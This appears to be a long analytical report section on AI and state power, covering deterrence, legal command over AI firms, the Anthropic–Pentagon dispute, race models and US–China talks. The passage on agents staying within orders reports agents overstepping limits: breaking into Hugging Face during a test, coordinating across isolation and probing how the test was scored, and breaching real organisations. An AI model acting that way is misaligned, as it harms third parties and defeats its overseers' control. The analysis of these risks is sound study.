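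In the earlier example of preventive war, a 1.2 per cent chance of nuclear war was enough to make attack a bad choice when the dispute was over income. A threat to use missiles is therefore hard to believe unless leaders are convinced that waiting would be disastrous, and leaders who are convinced of that may attack too readily. A threat of cyber sabotage is much easier to believe, but sabotage may only delay a project, especially since a company can keep copies of its model weights in several places. A delay would be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will push states towards verification.

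Several alternatives are meant to reduce the danger without threatening an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, calls MAIM compelling but prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who reaches AGI first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses RAND's mathematical models of the race and finds that shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

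Resilience and MAIM call for opposite approaches to building data centres. MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The UAE is considering interceptors, bunkers and mountain sites because Iranian drones have already reached the country. A data centre fortified against Iran would also be harder for China to sabotage, and Chinese planners could not be sure which country its builders meant to defend against.

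## Whether a state commands the AI workforce on its soil

A data centre strengthens a state only if the state can decide what the AI agents in it do. Amodei's comparison with humans and mice assumes that it can, but in the United States private companies own nearly all of the AI systems. The government therefore needs legal authority over those companies, and it needs agents that follow instructions. It also needs to keep rivals from obtaining the models, because they could run copies of the same agents.

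### What governments can order

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, which officials do regularly. He can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the 1950s but has barely used the allocation power since. Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026.

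A priority order could give the government a large AI workforce quickly. American data centres might run 24 to 123 million agents. A tenth of that would be 2.4 to 12 million, more than the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces. But the order would cover only work that the company already sells. If the government wanted a model without the usual contractual restrictions, it would argue that this was the same product on different terms, and the company would argue that it was a new one. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. He is more doubtful that officials could make a company retrain a model to remove learned limits, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and courts might treat training choices as protected speech.

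Seizing a company outright would be harder. President Truman took over the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could authorise one in an emergency, though. The federal government ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 until 1920.

Chinese law goes further, and companies have little chance of contesting it in court. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources after it orders mobilisation. Officials can often control companies without using either law. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. But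 China's authority over ByteDance doesn't extend to a data centre in Malaysia where ByteDance rents chips, because the Malaysian government could close it. China has firmer command over its companies than the United States has over its own, but Chinese companies have a much smaller AI workforce.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to change the terms on which it used Anthropic's model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

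In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and thought that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

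Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act can force an AI company to change its terms.

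Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the designation violated the first statute. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work, and that the company's good intentions did not matter. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the dissenting judge disagreed with the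 majority about how the statute defines a supply chain risk.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may use it.

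The government did a lot of damage to Anthropic but did not get the unrestricted Claude it had asked for. It could manage without it because other companies were willing to supply it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Rozenshtein reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted its terms for unclassified work and that xAI had accepted them for classified work. A refusal would hurt the state much more if it came from a company whose model was far ahead of the rest. Even with other suppliers available, the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and by August the government was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive settings.

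The executive would probably face fewer constraints in a major war. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it said it did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Officials can also put pressure on companies through export controls. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, threatened to use them against companies that do not cooperate. The order of June 2026 had already shown how quickly such controls can take a model away from its users. But export controls can only stop agents from working, which is much easier than making a reluctant company's agents do a particular job well.

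### Whether the agents stay within their orders

A government with full legal authority would still depend on how its AI agents behave. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly.

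Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so OpenAI did not lose much time. But for a while one of the most capable models in the country was too unreliable for its developer to release, and an estimate of the country's AI workforce based on chip counts would still have included every agent that model could run.

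All these cases come from tests in which developers deliberately give agents difficult or tempting tasks, so they are poor evidence of how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work. But even a tiny failure rate matters in a large workforce. If 24 million agents each did ten tasks a day and exceeded their authority once in a million tasks, there would be 240 incidents a day. Most might be trivial, such as reading a file without permission, but if one were an intrusion into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

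People disobey too, but states still run armies by using ranks, inspections and courts. It also helps that soldiers have different weaknesses, whereas agents with the same weights may all go wrong in the same way at once, as the 700 did. A careful government would therefore give the agents less access or have people check more of their work, and either precaution would make the workforce less valuable.

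Perfect obedience would create a different problem, because people in government may give unlawful orders. Amodei points out that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to object to such orders. He proposes that autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps through an off switch held by judges. This would make the weapons slightly less useful to whoever is in office, but it would also make it harder for one person who controls them to stage a coup.

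### What a thief gains

A rival can get the same workers by stealing the model weights, without commanding a company. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security. The highest is meant to stop the most capable states, and the report concludes that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

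Someone who steals a model's weights gains the AI workers' skill but still needs chips to run the model. A group with 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, which would cost around $50 million, could run between 1,000 and 5,000 agents on a leading model. That many agents would hardly affect a country's economic output, but they could matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a weapons project, where a few very skilled workers may be enough. The thief could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, for far less than the original training cost, or search it for weaknesses that every legitimate copy shares.

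A state with many chips gains more from stealing a model because it can stop using them for training. In the earlier example, the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and runs agents on 7 million of them, while the follower has 1 million and uses half for training. If the follower stole the leader's model, it could run agents on all its chips. The leader's advantage in chips for agents would fall from 14:1 to 7:1, and both states would have equally good agents.

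Stealing the leader's model would bring a modest improvement in quality on most tasks, since the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind, though the gain could be larger in cyber operations. It would also be temporary, because the leader would keep improving its model and a follower that had stopped training would have to steal again within months. Adapting the stolen model to Huawei's chips would take time too. Theft can erase a lead in model quality much more easily than a lead in chips.

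### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if a government solves all these problems and commands a large AI workforce, the result could be bad for its citizens. They draw on the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A ruler who depends on taxing wages has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated people earn more. If the money comes from an oil field, the ruler mainly needs engineers, guards and foreign buyers.

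Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect once it can do most work. Companies would first hire fewer junior staff and later replace more senior ones. Governments would then get little of their income from workers, who could no longer gain much by threatening to strike. People would lose bargaining power even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. To prevent this, Drago and Laine propose spreading AI widely, building tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their economic importance.

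The American government is still far from this position. It collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly 84 per cent of it from individual income tax and payroll taxes. The leading AI developers' revenue might reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If the government somehow took 30 per cent of that, it would collect $300 billion, or about 6 per cent of its 2024 revenue. It could also tax other companies that saved on wages, but it would still need its working taxpayers for years.

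The comparison with oil is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Michael Ross's *The Oil Curse* (2012) found that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it put much of the income into a public fund. Norway's case supports Drago and Laine's advice to strengthen institutions early, but it also means the curse is avoidable.

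AI could nevertheless weaken citizens more than oil did. A ruler with oil money still has to pay people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and those people can refuse or change sides. AI agents and robots might do that work in their place. The risk is greatest where a government already faces few checks, since it would have fewer to dismantle.

### When nobody is in command

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a future in which rulers lose control as well, without an AI rebellion or a planned coup. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, officials, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, those institutions have less need to respond to what people want.

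Competition drives the process. A ministry that lets agents draft and approve its decisions works faster than one that makes officials read everything, and a company that does the same undercuts its rivals. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, but the remaining officials understand less and less of what they sign, and reversing course becomes harder. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, if companies run mostly by AI make most of the money, they can also influence laws and the news that voters read. The state could then be very powerful as measured by its resources, even though no person was really directing it.

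One objection is that people can keep their influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections also depend on people, including officials who count the votes and soldiers who obey the winner. Another objection is that agents that served their users well would warn those users that they were losing control. The warning would help a voter or minister who was free to act on it, but it would help less if every minister knew that slowing down meant falling behind another country.

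Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That would help citizens contest particular decisions, but it wouldn't make the government depend on them. The argument that institutions respond to the people they depend on is persuasive. It is much less certain how far institutions will stop depending on people, because AI agents still fail at most whole projects and robots are scarce.

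### Companies as powers of their own

If a state no longer directs its AI workforce, the companies that own the workforce might. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amodei compares the danger to the East India Company, an English trading firm that came to rule much of India.

The East India Company received its charter in 1600 and traded for a century and a half before it conquered Bengal. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes there, which helped pay for an army of around 200,000 by the early nineteenth century. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, after it needed a government loan, but many MPs held its shares. The British state took over the company's rule in India only in 1858, after a huge rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers.

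AI companies are much weaker than the East India Company was. They have no armies and collect no taxes. American officials could send police to a data centre in Virginia the same day, whereas messages between London and Calcutta took months. The East India Company also had a legal monopoly on English trade with Asia for most of its history. AI companies compete with each other, which is partly why the Pentagon could replace Anthropic. A single company would have to eliminate its competitors and acquire an enormous amount of physical capital before it could outgrow the rest of the world.

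An AI company could in one respect be harder to control than the East India Company, which depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and lenders, any of whom could desert it. A company whose agents wrote its software and ran its operations would need far fewer people who could refuse an order or report a crime. Governments would also find it harder to act against a company once their own tax offices and armies ran on its models.

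Nationalisation is one possible answer. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) made the opposite case, pointing out that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management. Public ownership would settle most questions about legal authority, but it would not make the agents more reliable. It would also give the government the independence from its citizens that Drago and Laine fear, and remove the rival suppliers that let the Pentagon do without Anthropic.

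Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he wants checks on both. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The British Parliament first tried to regulate the East India Company 85 years before it ended the company's rule in India, which suggests that the timing of such checks matters.

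## Whether states should compete for AI capacity

A government that is unsure how much AI capacity will matter may still want more of it than its rivals have. It can treat a lead as insurance that will be valuable if AI transforms armies and economies and will otherwise have cost only money. But a build-up may increase the danger it is meant to insure against, because it may alarm other governments into starting their own, and developers in a hurry may neglect safety. The case for competing therefore depends on how large these side effects are.

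### What a lead is for

A lead in AI can make a state safer and give it something to bargain with. A country with the best cyber agents can find faults in its own networks before others do. With its order of June 2026, the US government showed that it can cut foreign users off from leading models almost overnight. These advantages are greatest over countries with little AI capacity of their own and much smaller over China, which has nuclear weapons, leverage over rare earth supplies, and models only about half a year behind American ones.

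China also can't be sure what an American build-up is for. Political scientists call this the security dilemma: a state that arms to protect itself looks threatening to others, so they arm too, and all of them may end up spending more and being less safe. The dilemma is mild when a state builds something plainly defensive, such as a fortress. It is worse with data centres, because outsiders cannot see whether the agents inside are repairing a hospital's software or preparing to break into it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

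According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), arms races are associated with a much higher probability of war when the states are already rivals, as the United States and China are. But states also arm because they expect a war, so the races may not have caused all of those wars. The paper leaves open whether "AI arms race" is the right label, since governments may just be modernising their forces. It also notes that cheap drones in Ukraine have arguably helped defenders more than attackers. If AI also favours defenders, a rival's build-up is less frightening.

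Another reason to seek a lead is to keep autocracies from having it. Amodei thinks powerful AI could make autocratic repression deeper and perhaps permanent, so he wants the strongest nations to be democracies. That is a good reason for a small democracy to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But an American lead does little for people who already live under an autocracy, because their government can spy on them with models that are six months old. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Concern about repression is therefore as much a reason to limit how governments may use AI on their own citizens as it is to seek a lead over other states.

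### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner defends racing partly on safety grounds, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it to make sure its AI stays under control. A country two years ahead could pause development for six months and still be in front, then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that this argument assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the American terms. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

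In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a randomly assigned capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

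Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

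With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they agreed on full safety, each would still win half the time, and the value of the race to each would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But either team could then improve its own chances by cheating.

The table applies the formulas in the paper to the case where μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
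|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody can measure enmity or μ in the real world, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they do show what makes a race more dangerous. In this model, enmity, extra competitors and information all raise the risk. Information does so because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has more reason to cut corners. A higher μ lowers the risk because cutting corners then helps a team less relative to skill.

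The model also supports Aschenbrenner's point to some extent, because a larger lead allows more safety. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between teams. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to Δ below the leader's, and at that level the added risk cancels what it would gain by winning. If enmity is 1, a lead of 1 allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2. The American lead over China looks narrow, and the best American developers seem to be even closer to each other.

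In this model the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and found that races are usually more dangerous the more a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. They also found that information can lead states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a state that is behind holds back unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that state is not very capable. A lead can thus calm a race between states that tolerate each other, but trying to gain one may make them more hostile.

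How much safety work reduces a country's lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. If American companies held back every new model for a month of tests but continued their research, their lead over China in released models would fall once, from 6.5 to 5.5 months, and stay there. If they slowed their research by 10 per cent, they would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, and the lead would last more than five years even if China kept its present pace. China would probably slow down too, because its developers learn partly from the outputs of American models. Even a short lead therefore leaves enough time for thorough testing, though not for a long pause that only one country observes.

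### A coalition of democracies

The United States could not keep a lead by itself, since it depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips. These suppliers are all in friendly countries, which makes competition look winnable. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes turning these ties into a formal coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and together deny them to adversaries.

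Besides controlling exports, the coalition's members would adopt compatible rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so that companies did not face different rules in each country. They would defend each other against hostile AI, which would require enough drones, cyberdefences and computing capacity for classified work. They would also help spread AI's benefits, for example by harmonising how they approve medicines, and would coordinate economic support if AI destroyed jobs.

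To join the coalition, a country would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants in the United States, including bans on using fully autonomous weapons at home and on governments buying personal data from companies and analysing it in bulk. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs. Like-minded democracies would join first, then other countries willing to meet the standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually belong. The coalition would try to make staying outside "less and less attractive".

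Guaranteed chips are a better reason for the Netherlands or Japan to give up Chinese business than the MATCH Act's threat to extend American rules to their companies. The coalition's terms of entry are harder to apply. The United States does not meet them itself, because its agencies can still buy personal data in bulk, and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 fighting a contract that ruled out mass surveillance. The coalition could hardly exclude the country whose companies own most of the chips, so the terms would bind small members more than the largest one. Turning away the Gulf monarchies might send their money and electricity to China, while admitting them would weaken the promise about repression. Allies will also remember that the June 2026 order cut them off along with everyone else.

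The proposal would also intensify the security dilemma. China could join only by changing how it governs, so its leaders would probably see the coalition as containment despite the open invitation. Amodei answers that the coalition would leave democracies better placed even if some regimes never joined. That is reasonable if conflict with China is coming anyway, but much less so if the coalition helps to cause it.

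### Whether there is a race

In the racing model, teams cut safety because they want to win, so leaders' beliefs about the prize matter as much as the prize. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If China believes the story, it may start to race, which would make the story true.

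According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and many of those who talk most about China stand to gain from the investment and loose regulation that such talk encourages. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use the race with China to oppose rules at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, called a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style regulation.

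People with a stake in saying there is a race may still be right. Chinese companies build models close to the American ones, and CAICT, the Chinese ministry's think tank, wants computing power to reshape national advantage. A government that wanted to race in secret would not announce it. But Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also point out that Washington let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in a race for survival. The evidence fits ordinary commercial and military rivalry better than it fits both governments racing to superintelligence. It is harder to show that talk of a race alone would change Chinese policy, since China has also had American export controls to react to.

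Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays by experts who also worry about how the arms race metaphor affects other countries. The economist Diane Coyle thinks it makes middle powers feel that they have to choose a side. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project that published the essays, objects that nobody knows where the finish line is, so each competitor concludes that it must never slow down or help anyone else. She prefers the example of the space race, where rivalry led to shared rules. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, more than two years before the first moon landing, but the moon was an easier subject for an agreement than AI because neither country expected it to decide the military balance.

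The dispute affects whether American regulation has to wait for an agreement with China. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the historian Niall Ferguson argues that no one can control the competition among American companies until the US and China reach an agreement. If the race is mainly between those companies, Congress could slow it without waiting for Beijing. A few months of testing would reduce the American lead so little that Ferguson's condition seems too strict for modest rules, though it is more convincing for a halt to research.

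### Chips as the new steel

Governments competing for power tend to pursue what they can count. In 1958 China set out to double its steel output in a year. Villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces, much of the metal was useless, and the neglect of the harvest contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in steel production in the 1970s and collapsed in 1991. Steel output became a poor sign of industrial strength once it was the goal, rather than the result of factories making what customers wanted.

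The same could happen with computing capacity. A ministry that has to report its exaflops can fill a building with chips that nobody uses, and CAICT's national total includes idle servers. The danger is smaller in the United States, where most of the money is private and owners soon notice the money they lose on idle chips. The danger grows when governments pay for the chips or guarantee the loans.

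Competition for capacity may also divert money from putting AI to use. The useful work a country gets from its chips is roughly its capacity multiplied by the share that does something valuable. Raising that share from a fifth to three-tenths adds as much as buying 50 per cent more chips. Ding's history suggests that wide use matters more than leadership in a new industry. Supporters of a build-up can reply that more chips make AI cheaper, which helps it spread, and that a government cannot simply redirect private investment into training nurses and builders. But a government can decide where its own subsidies go. A country that already has most of the world's chips probably gains more by helping its firms use them than by paying for extra ones.

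### What Washington and Beijing are doing

American strategy puts leadership first. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and the government has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and seek global dominance in AI. Its actions are less consistent. It licensed H200 sales to China, then tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026. It runs a programme to export American AI, yet TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that on 20 November Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would keep more of the AI workforce on American soil but would leave allies little to gain from a coalition.

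China's official plans emphasise the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. This emphasis suits a country short of chips and fits Ding's theory, but officials can inflate adoption rates by installing software nobody needs. In July 2025 China also published an action plan on global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Those proposals may be sincere, but China also has an interest in rules that restrain the leader while it is behind.

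Some of the pressure to slow down comes from the companies. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued in August for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei's two positions, that democracies should lead and that everyone should slow down, are consistent only if those ahead give up some of their lead for safety.

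Trump played down these calls, but on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. No court can enforce it. It could still be useful if the auditors publish what they find, but a company can drop its commitments when a rival puts it under pressure, which is when they matter most.

The two governments have also begun to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two statements, which differ mainly in terminology because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would open or which incidents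 would justify using it.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into another country's computers without permission. A quick call could then help show that the intrusion was an accident and not an attack. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the September results may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on, since China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

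Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The promise is worth having but hard to verify, because an officer may approve in seconds what software has already decided. Trump also opposed global rules on AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next chance to go further should be the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

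### Policies that make sense either way

A government has reason to protect model weights whether or not it believes it is in a race. Theft would shorten the lead of a state that wants one, and it could give a dangerous model to a group that ignores safety. Testing models before release and requiring companies to report incidents are also useful under both views. Supporters of competition need to know whether AI agents will obey orders, and incident reports would provide information to share through the incident channel with China.

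States have a reason to share AI safety methods even with rivals, because no state gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend the same approach to AI and think that joint safety research could succeed even if wider agreements fail. But a method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to an army. Governments would therefore have to choose what to share, and methods for detecting dangerous behaviour are probably safer to share than methods for training agents to work better.

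Helping firms adopt AI is also worthwhile in either case, as is a small reserve of chips for essential services in countries that rent most of their capacity, and neither policy threatens anyone. The case for tighter chip controls depends much more on whether conflict with China is likely, since they preserve the American lead but also give China a reason to feel threatened. A treaty to halt development would suit only those who think the danger is severe, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms would eventually let developers get around it with ordinary hardware.

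In models of AI races, two rivals can both take more risks when they learn that they are close, but complete secrecy makes it hard to build trust. Governments could share how they test and protect their AI systems without revealing how well those systems perform.
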